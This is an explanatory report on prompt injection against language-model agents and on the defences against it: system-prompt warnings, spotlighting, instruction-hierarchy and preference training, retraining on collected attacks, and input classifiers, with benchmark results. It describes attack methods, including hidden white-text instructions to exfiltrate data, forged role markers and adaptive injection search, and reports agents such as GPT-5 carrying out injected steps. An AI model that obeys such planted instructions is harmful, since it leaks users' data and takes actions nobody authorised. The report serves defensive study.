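# Reducing the risks of AI-generated output: preventing prompt injection, limiting context and filtering output

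## What prompt injection is and where a defence can act

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies have built such models into mail clients, browsers, search engines and office software, where strangers write much of what the model reads. An attacker who gets a few sentences into that material may be able to falsify a summary, start an unauthorised action, or exfiltrate private data, which means sending it to someone not entitled to it.

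### One stream of tokens

Before a model answers a question, software assembles a context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output: instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's request comes next, followed by anything the software has fetched to help with it.

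The software cuts this text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and turns each into a number. The model uses these numbers to compute how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Every token in the context goes through the same computation, whoever wrote it. Developers can add markers to show where a document begins and ends, and training gives those markers some influence over what follows. But the markers are tokens too, and they only change how likely each next token is. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in a stranger's document from affecting the output as strongly as a sentence in the system prompt.

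An agent is a language model that works in steps and can act through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives details such as an email's recipient and message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Text that changes the model's next few tokens can therefore change what the agent does.

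### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison, a software developer, was responding to an experiment that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had given GPT-3, an OpenAI model, an English sentence to translate into French. The sentence contained an order to disregard the directions and output a joke instead, and GPT-3 output the joke. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still output the joke. Developers were building products the same way, by joining a fixed prompt to whatever the user typed. Within days Twitter users had taken over a recruitment company's automated account, which replied to posts about remote work, and one of them got it to repeat its instructions. The idea had already appeared a few months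 before Willison's post, in May 2022, when a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" and Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection".

These were direct injections, in which the attacker types into the application as any user would and overrides the developer's instructions. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it tries to make a model break its own safety rules. Making a translation service output a joke is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks no safety rule. One message can attempt both. The terms are used loosely, and Google, for example, describes direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot.

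Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material it reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of it in *Not what you've signed up for*, and Willison credits them with the term. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a place to leave text that the model will later retrieve. The victim is the user, who has typed a harmless request. Greshake and colleagues listed web pages that a search might return, code repositories, emails and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot as possible places for an injection. They showed that instructions invisible to a human reader of a web page could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and they tried further attacks on test applications they built. They also warned that an injection could spread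 as a worm, because a mail assistant that both reads and sends messages could pass it on to the next assistant.

Indirect prompt injection exploits untrusted text, meaning any text in the context that someone other than the developer or user could have written or altered. This includes even a file on a company's own server if an outsider supplied it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw that security engineers have known about since the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input, such as a username, directly into an SQL query. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then change the query, which may delete a table or expose the database's contents.

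Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the username belongs and passes the username separately. The database engine treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, so no wording can turn it into a command. This works because databases already handle commands and values differently.

Willison hoped language models could have something like parameterised queries, with one field for the instructions and others for named blocks of data. One OpenAI model already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but injections placed in the input still worked. In April 2023 he added to his post that the equivalent of a parameterised query looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture. Four days after proposing the name, he had already conceded in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*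 that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, returned to the comparison with SQL injection to warn against it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that colleagues with a background in web security had assumed the two problems were alike, which can lead them to trust defences that do not work. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, mark the data or try to detect attacks, but each method tries to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

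David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. He calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot remove the risk. When a model controls tools, developers should assume that an attack could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He also fears that history will repeat itself. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases, and it took a decade of breaches to establish better habits.

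His argument rests on how the models work, and he states its conclusion as "a good chance" rather than a proof. It explains why nobody can offer a guarantee, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often attacks succeed. Training might make success rare without making it impossible. The argument also doesn't cover the conventional software around the model, which can refuse to send an email to an unknown address whatever the model produces. Google, which sells this kind of product, takes much the same view of the model itself. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" before moving on.

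### A purchasing assistant and five points of defence

Suppose a manufacturer gives its buyers a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads suppliers' emails and contracts, searches the company's internal files and can send email. Greshake and colleagues warned about this combination of abilities in assistants that can read a message, look up personal data and send email accordingly.

A buyer receives a supplier's renewal offer as a PDF and asks the assistant to compare it with the current contract and draft a reply. The PDF also contains a paragraph, in white text on a white page, instructing AI systems to find the prices rival suppliers have quoted and email them to an outside address. The supplier may have added this paragraph, or someone may have broken into the supplier's mailbox and added it.

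With no defence in place, the attack could run as follows. Software extracts the text of the PDF, including the white letters, and adds it to the context beside the system prompt and the buyer's request. The model then calls a tool to search the internal files for competing quotes, which would look like reasonable research for a price comparison. The search results enter the context, and the next tool call sends an email containing the quotes. The buyer receives a good summary of the offer and has no reason to suspect anything.

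A defence can act at five points along this path.

1. The first is the model itself. Before any document arrives, the company that makes the model can train it to give less weight to instructions in untrusted text, and the developer can word the system prompt to the same end. If this works, the assistant compares the offer with the contract and the white paragraph has no effect.
2. Incoming text is the next opportunity. An input filter checks text before the model acts on it, and on finding the paragraph it could block the PDF or cut the passage out. The filter may be a list of suspicious phrases, a second language model, or a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.
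3. Developers can also shrink the context. Context reduction means keeping out of the context, or removing from it, whatever the current task does not need. If the assistant receives only the price table and the contract terms, the white paragraph may never reach it. If it cannot open rival quotes during this task, it has none to leak.
4. Permitted actions come after the model has produced a tool call. Conventional software decides whether to carry the call out. It can refuse any recipient outside an approved list, or hold each message until the buyer has read it.
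5. Last comes the output. An output filter checks what the model has produced before it reaches a person or another program. A contextual output filter judges a response together with the request, the sources, the user's rights or the policy in force, and could therefore catch one supplier's prices in a letter to another. This check matters even for an assistant that cannot send email, because a web address inside an answer can carry data out, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot demonstrated.

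*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to defend at more than one point. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including memory, tool execution and coordination with other agents, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. His layers do not match the five points above, and the survey has a single author. Even so, a filter on incoming email does nothing about an instruction that arrives through a search result. The white paragraph has to pass several stages before it does any damage, and each is another chance to stop it.

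### How to measure a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on what the testers count. They can count individual attempts and divide the successful ones by the total. They can also count scenarios, such as the purchasing assistant and the renewal offer, where the attacker gets several tries and the attack counts as successful if any try works.

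The success rate per attempt and the success rate per scenario can differ widely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A defence that fails against 1% of attempts would then fail in about 10% of scenarios after ten attempts and about 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are seldom independent. If the attack always worked in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, the rate per scenario would stay at 1% however many attempts the attacker made. A rate per scenario is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and a rate per attempt is a poor guide to whether an attacker who can send a new email every day will eventually succeed.

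Who chooses the attacks matters just as much. A static test, which uses a fixed set of known attacks, is easy to repeat and lets developers compare two versions of a product on equal terms, but a defence may do well by recognising the set. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. David C gives two reasons to take adaptive tests more seriously: there are endless ways to rephrase an attack that a filter has learned to block, and a real attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

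Filters also wrongly flag some harmless items, and the share of harmless items they flag is called the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if this rate is low. If the purchasing assistant receives 1,000 documents a day, one of them malicious, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% will hold up about ten harmless documents for each malicious one.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. The search flagged 20,350 pages, and manual checks confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The search wrongly flagged fewer than one page in 100,000 across the whole collection, but more than half of the pages it flagged were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection that contain the same phrases.

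### Attacks in the wild

Most of the evidence on real attacks comes from the public web, because researchers can search it but not a company's mail. After adding two further sources, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections. Site operators had put 78% of them on their own sites, often to keep AI crawlers from copying content or to make bots reveal themselves. The largest group was meant to disrupt the reading model with nonsense, and others were meant to get favourable reviews or better placement in AI search. Only 13 were meant to steal data. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, up to 8% of these injections worked on smaller models that received the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% worked where the page kept its structure. These success rates are for crude attacks, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections the team found.

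In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own search of web archives. It found many pranks, much search promotion and few serious attempts at theft. Its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, and the increase may be based on small numbers. Both searches started from known phrases, so they could have missed a carefully worded injection.

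Later reports point to more deliberate crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* relays a claim by another firm, Forever Security, that it caught a live attack on a customer's coding agent.

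Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* is the most relevant report for the purchasing assistant. It describes sellers on criminal forums advertising tools that place injections in emails, PDF files and calendar invitations. Proofpoint sells email security and so has a commercial interest in the threat, but it concedes that the great majority of reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, and that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

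## Training and prompting a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the system prompt. The developer of the purchasing assistant can write that documents only supply information and that the model must not follow instructions in them. This takes minutes and needs no access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Goodside tried a warning like this in 2022 and it failed, and the results of a larger test at Microsoft two years later were not much more encouraging.

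In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with one keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, had to summarise the documents with no defence, about 60% of the attacks worked. A warning in the system prompt barely lowered that figure. The warning helped an older model, text-davinci-003, rather more, but many attacks still worked.

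Hines and colleagues also tried putting a few worked examples in the prompt, including an injection and the right response to it. The attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo fell below 5%, but they did not trust the result because they had drawn the examples and the test attacks from the same set of known attacks. The test therefore could not show how the model would handle a new attack.

Developers can also repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, so that the user's instruction comes last. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. Across five kinds of fixed attack, repetition cut the average success rate from 33.3% to 17.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 6.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models. Without any attack, it modestly lowered the share of tasks completed, from 61.9% to 60.8% on Qwen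 and from 40.2% to 36.1% on Llama. Repetition is worthwhile because it adds only a line of text and roughly halved the attack success rate, but about one attack in six still worked on Qwen.

### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues proposed a stronger measure, which they called spotlighting. Software changes the untrusted text so that it looks different from the rest of the context, and the system prompt tells the model about the change. Delimiters put a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all its words. Encoding rewrites the whole document in another notation, such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that large models can decode. A sentence from a supplier's offer would reach the model in one of these forms:

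| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | `Delivery takes ten days.` |
| Delimiters | `<<Delivery takes ten days.>>` |
| Datamarking | `Delivery^takes^ten^days.` |
| Encoding in base64 | `RGVsaXZlcnkgdGFrZXMgdGVuIGRheXMu` |

Delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8% when it answered questions about them, and encoding lowered it to 0% and 1.8%. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding greatly reduced the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often misread the encoded text, while GPT-4 handled most of the tests. Some attacks in encoded documents may therefore have failed only because GPT-3.5-Turbo could not read them.

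Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters because an attacker who learns them can imitate them. They tell developers to assume the system prompt has leaked and to generate a new random marker for every request. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has one chance in *N*^*k* of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million possibilities.

Nobody is sure why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suppose that it makes the origin of the text more obvious to the model, but they admit that they lack a clear understanding. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a different explanation. Google's researchers inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of an email. They found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger the model, while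 leaving the email readable enough to summarise. On that account, the marker makes instructions harder for the model to recognise, rather than teaching it where the text came from. The researchers expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

Results on newer models are weaker. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that spotlighting lowered the average attack success rate only from 33.3% to 29.1%. It made almost no difference to injections that imitate the markers of a trusted role, which succeeded 45.7% of the time with spotlighting and 46.2% without it. But the team used delimiters, the form Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so the result provides little evidence of how well datamarking or encoding would work today.

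### The instruction hierarchy

Training can build a similar rule into a model's weights, which prompting leaves unchanged. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at OpenAI that later work builds on, ranks the parts of the context by privilege. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs.

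A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the assistant's purpose. For example, if a developer sets up a car sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the model should do so. To teach this, the team split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

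The model should respond as though it had never seen an instruction that conflicts with a higher-priority one or is unrelated to it, and refuse only if it cannot do so. For tasks such as summarising a text, Wallace and colleagues built the training examples in four steps.

1. A language model writes an injection aimed at the task, which becomes part of the input.
2. A model answers with an extra warning in its system prompt, telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data.
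3. GPT-4 checks the answer, and the team discards every case in which the injection worked anyway.
4. The team removes the warning and trains the model to give the same answer without it.

The trained model should then behave as if the warning were always there. For web browsing, the team rewarded another language model for writing injections that confused the target model. They put those injections into search results and trained the target on the answers it would have given without them. They assumed that a model should ignore every instruction in a tool result. This does not always hold, since a coding agent that opens a project's installation guide is supposed to follow the steps in it.

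Wallace and colleagues applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They reported that defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63% and robustness to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. Both the results and the model are now dated. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Wallace and colleagues' work as the first training-based response to the problem, and proposes a five-level hierarchy in which more serious violations count for more.

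OpenAI later trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, to follow the hierarchy. When He and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on average. They also ran an adaptive test on 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks on them had already worked against an undefended Qwen3-4B. A program that could revise its injection up to 248 times per task hijacked gpt-oss-20b on 37 of the 40. Nobody can tell how much the training helped without a version of the same model that lacks it, but it clearly did not make the model safe to use on untrusted text without other safeguards.

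### Structured queries and preference training

Two methods from academic researchers train a model on the boundary between instructions and data. Chen, Piet and colleagues published StruQ, short for structured queries, in 2025. A structured query keeps the instruction and the data in separate fields, much as Willison had hoped in 2022. Software joins the fields with reserved separators and must remove any copies of them from incoming text so that an outsider cannot forge the boundary. The separators offer no protection until the model has learned in training what they mean.

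StruQ teaches a model to ignore injected instructions by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. The data field of a training example contains an injected instruction, and the target answer responds only to the real one. Training makes the target answer more probable by reducing the loss −log π(*a* | *x*), where π(*a* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the target answer *a* after reading *x*, the context with the injection.

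SecAlign, from an overlapping team, adds a wrong answer. Each training example has a context and a pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For the purchasing assistant, the context would hold the system prompt, the buyer's request and the PDF with its white paragraph. The preferred response *a* compares the offer with the contract, and the rejected response *b* starts searching for rival suppliers' quotes. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on such pairs, uses this loss:

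loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*) ) − log( π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*) ) ] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability. Dividing by π₀ measures how much training has changed each response's probability. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns to produce the preferred response and avoid the rejected one.

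Later tests of Meta-SecAlign, a set of Llama models trained in this way, show that the training helped more against fixed attacks than against the program that revised its injections. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that the training cut the average success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 13.5% to 0.8%. On the 40 hard tasks, the program succeeded on seven before the training and five after it. The training also reduced the share of tasks the model completed when nobody was attacking it, from 40.2% to 29.9%.

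### INFUSE: prompting and training on longer tasks

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and use a fixed set of tools. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of agents that could run any command inside an isolated container. The agents had 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. The team wrote 56 attack scenarios, ranging from stealing credentials to installing malicious packages, and planted them where an agent would come across them while working, including in file contents, settings and terminal output. They ran 19 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them with no defence.

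The team used GPT-4o-mini to judge each run, and it classed an average of 19.6% of undefended attacks as successful. Automatic checks for concrete damage gave a rate of 15.4%. GPT-4o-mini probably missed some successful attacks, because in a sample weighted towards disputed runs, it missed 24 of the 60 runs that people marked as hijacked.

Greater capability alone did not make models resistant to attack. Attacks succeeded on GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Across 16 of the models, attack success was only slightly lower for those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (a correlation of −0.28). Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the logs that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as necessary steps and carried them out alongside the user's task. It finished that task in 94.3% of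 attacked runs, so many users would have had no reason to look further. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short.

The team then compared five defences on five of the models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been most vulnerable. The most effective defence, which they call instructional hardening, puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only what is inside them, and adds a short reminder after the output of every command. It cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Delimiters that named the source of each piece of text reduced the rate to 25.7%. Having the model paraphrase incoming text first reduced it to 41.9% but made two of the models more vulnerable. Two classifiers applied to incoming text did no better than paraphrasing.

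The effect of hardening on usefulness varied by model. By the judge's count, hardening raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect on the model they use.

A drop from 58.2% to 14.3% is far better than anything Hines and colleagues got from a warning alone. Newer models may follow their prompts more closely, and a reminder after every command may work better than a single warning at the start, but INFUSE does not separate these two possible explanations. For four of the five models, the team ran hardening on only seven of the ten tasks, so the averages do not compare exactly the same runs. The team also did not rewrite the attacks to get around the reminder.

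INFUSE also provides evidence for preference training. In a separate comparison, Meta-SecAlign cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed. When the team replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks, only 22.4% worked again.

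### Retraining on collected attacks

StruQ and SecAlign used training injections built from templates or written by hand. AI companies now often train against attacks that they find by testing their own models. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes planting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude models for recognising them and refusing to comply. A developer can automate the search for attacks, keep every one that works and retrain the model on the collection, though a larger collection may not give a stronger defence.

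He and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026 using RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published programs that learn by trial and error to write injections. They ran each program against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 practice tasks and collected its successful attacks. They then retrained each model on each collection, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They tested the retrained models on the 40 hard tasks with three kinds of attack absent from training, two of them adaptive, and recorded the worst result of the three.

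PISmith found more attacks against both models, but its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

| Model and retraining method | Attacks collected: RL-Hammer | Attacks collected: PISmith | Tasks hijacked of 40, after RL-Hammer's collection | Tasks hijacked of 40, after PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 | 19 |
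| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 | 8 |

The widest gap is in the first row, where the worst hijack rate was 47.5% after training on PISmith's collection and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and on Llama the collections were almost the same size. The results are good evidence that more attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

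He and colleagues blame repetition. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by using the technique again on other tasks. Both programs include a mechanism to encourage variety, but these mechanisms respond to differences in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their program could satisfy its mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore contain only a few techniques, and retraining the model on them leaves it open to other techniques.

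To check this, the team used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful attack and condensed the descriptions into a small set of basic techniques. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well this set explained attacks from a different source. The score for RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. The score for PISmith stopped rising early in the search and sometimes fell.

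Their remedy, also called PIPETTE, changes both the search and the retraining. During the search, an attack that works receives a bonus of 1 − *e*, where *e* is a score for how fully known techniques explain the attack, so a new technique receives nearly the full bonus and a reworded copy of a known attack almost none. During retraining, the model learns to write out, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request.

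The retraining also rewards individual tokens. Because the developer planted the injection and knows exactly what it says, software can compute how probable each token would be if someone had told the model to ignore the injection, and how probable if someone had told it to obey. The reward for a token *y* is

log( π(*y* | told to ignore) / π(*y* | told to obey) )

which is positive for tokens that fit the user's task and negative for tokens that fit the attacker's. A single reward at the end of a task cannot show the model where it went wrong. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway scores zero, exactly like an agent that obeys it. Simpler retraining can make agents give up too readily. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama completed only 15.5% of its tasks with no attack present, down from 40.2%.

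Combining the new search with the old retraining methods lowered the worst result in all four set-ups, to between one and eight hijacked tasks out of 40. The new search also produced the largest collections of attacks, which suggests that size does no harm if the attacks are varied. On Qwen3.6-27B, the full method cut the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack on the 40 tasks from 70% to 5%. On gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%, so the attack still succeeded on four tasks. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before.

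He and his colleagues designed both the method and the test, and the test was small. The adaptive attackers ran on a 4-billion-parameter model with about 250 attempts per task, and the team concedes that attackers with a larger budget may succeed more often. They have not compared the scores for technique coverage with human judgement, and they do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* sensibly advises buyers that a vendor's count of successful attacks means little without the number of distinct techniques, the result against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and the share of ordinary tasks the hardened agent still completes.

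### Why a learned preference is not a guarantee

Training lowers the preference loss by making the hijacked response less likely, but no finite amount of training makes that response impossible, because a model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Software can avoid unlikely tokens by always choosing the most probable one, as He and colleagues did in their tests, but it can still produce the hijacked response because the attacker writes part of the context that determines the probabilities. A different wording can make a different token the most probable, and a program that can try hundreds of wordings needs only one that does this.

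Training also depends on correct role labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model trained on the hierarchy gives text more influence when it carries a privileged role's marker. If the surrounding software puts the wrong marker on a stranger's text, or a forged marker gets through, the training can give an attacker's instructions more influence.

Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model never to follow lower-ranking instructions would prevent injection but badly damage its ability to follow the instructions it should. A useful model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and GPT-5's runs in INFUSE show how easily a model can mistake a harmful instruction for a necessary step. Anthropic has a strong incentive to present its training well, yet it writes that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

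Hines and colleagues compare the problem to the early telephone network, which sent its control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the tones to frequencies that speech does not use, which stopped conversations from setting off the controls by accident. But people could still make free long-distance calls by deliberately producing the right tones. Telephone companies ended this by carrying the control signals on a separate channel. Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to do the same with current language models.

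## Screening incoming text for hidden instructions

An input filter is separate from the model it protects, so a developer can add one without retraining the model or redesigning the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) calls it the cheapest defence to deploy. When the supplier's PDF reaches the purchasing assistant, the filter follows five steps.

1. Software extracts the text. It has to extract everything the model will receive, including what a human reader would not see, such as the white paragraph. Emails can hide text too. ReversingLabs, a security company, describes an experiment in which researchers at Forcepoint hid an injection in an email's HTML code. An unprotected summariser followed it, and the reader saw no sign of tampering. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) warns of invisible characters as well.
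2. Next, the software divides the text. Many small classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is less than a page. Meta's instructions for its Prompt Guard classifiers are to split longer texts into segments, and Liu kept the highest score from any segment. Other detectors cut off whatever does not fit, so an injection on page three would go unchecked.
3. The filter gives each piece a score, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher score for text that looks more like an injection.
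4. It compares the score with a threshold. Many detectors use 0.5 by default. A developer can instead score a large sample of harmless documents from their own system and choose the threshold that only 1% of them reach. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through.
5. The software then acts. It can block the document, strip out the suspect passage, warn the user, send the text to a slower second check, or pass it on unchanged.

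Screening must finish before the agent uses the text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares detection methods and separates those that produce a score before the model starts its response from those that need part of the response. Only the first kind can block or quarantine the text before the response starts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the agent Manus ran code from a researcher's email and warned its owner only afterwards, a flaw that has since been fixed. A developer who runs the filter alongside the model to save time therefore has to hold back every answer and tool call until the filter returns its result.

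### Pattern rules

A pattern rule looks for fixed phrases or features, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions or a run of invisible characters. Ordinary software can apply thousands of rules in a fraction of a second, and a developer can see which rule matched. But a rule misses any wording its author did not foresee, and it also flags articles about attacks, as happened in Khodayari and colleagues' web search.

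There is little evidence that pattern rules stop a determined attacker. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including keyword filtering, on nine open models doing AgentDojo's banking tasks. Advanced injections got past nearly all the defences. Red Hat compares filters to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks but do not make a badly built website secure, and the comparison fits pattern rules particularly well. Rules are still useful for clear-cut jobs, such as removing invisible characters that no supplier needs.

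### Small trained classifiers

Classifiers learn from labelled examples which texts resemble injections. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields as a closed commercial service. Most of these classifiers read only the incoming text, not the user's request. They are far smaller than the models they protect, so they can check every tool result without much delay.

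A detector's published accuracy can be misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Liu, 2026) uses data from a public challenge to attack an email assistant, in which fewer than 1% of submissions fully succeeded. A program that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate on this data but would miss every successful attack. Liu therefore measured how many injections each detector caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts.

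Liu tested fifteen detectors, but no closed services such as Prompt Shields. To get tool results that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a language model, using tasks from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted known injections, replayed the same calls and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. A third test set, BIPIA, has injections in emails, tables and programming advice.

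| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

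The two columns on harmless results and blocked tasks use each detector's default threshold, and the detection columns use the 1% threshold. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool results, so false alarms on 30% of results can block 69% of tasks. Some false alarms were on plainly harmless text. For example, PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

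PIGuard's performance varies so much because of its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also contained most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing a sentence from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so the earlier exposure did not help. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the test attacks, as far as Liu could establish, but did include instructions planted in documents and tool results. Liu concludes that a detector works on text in the same form as its training examples. INFUSE found that chat-safety classifiers transfer poorly to agents, which fits this explanation.

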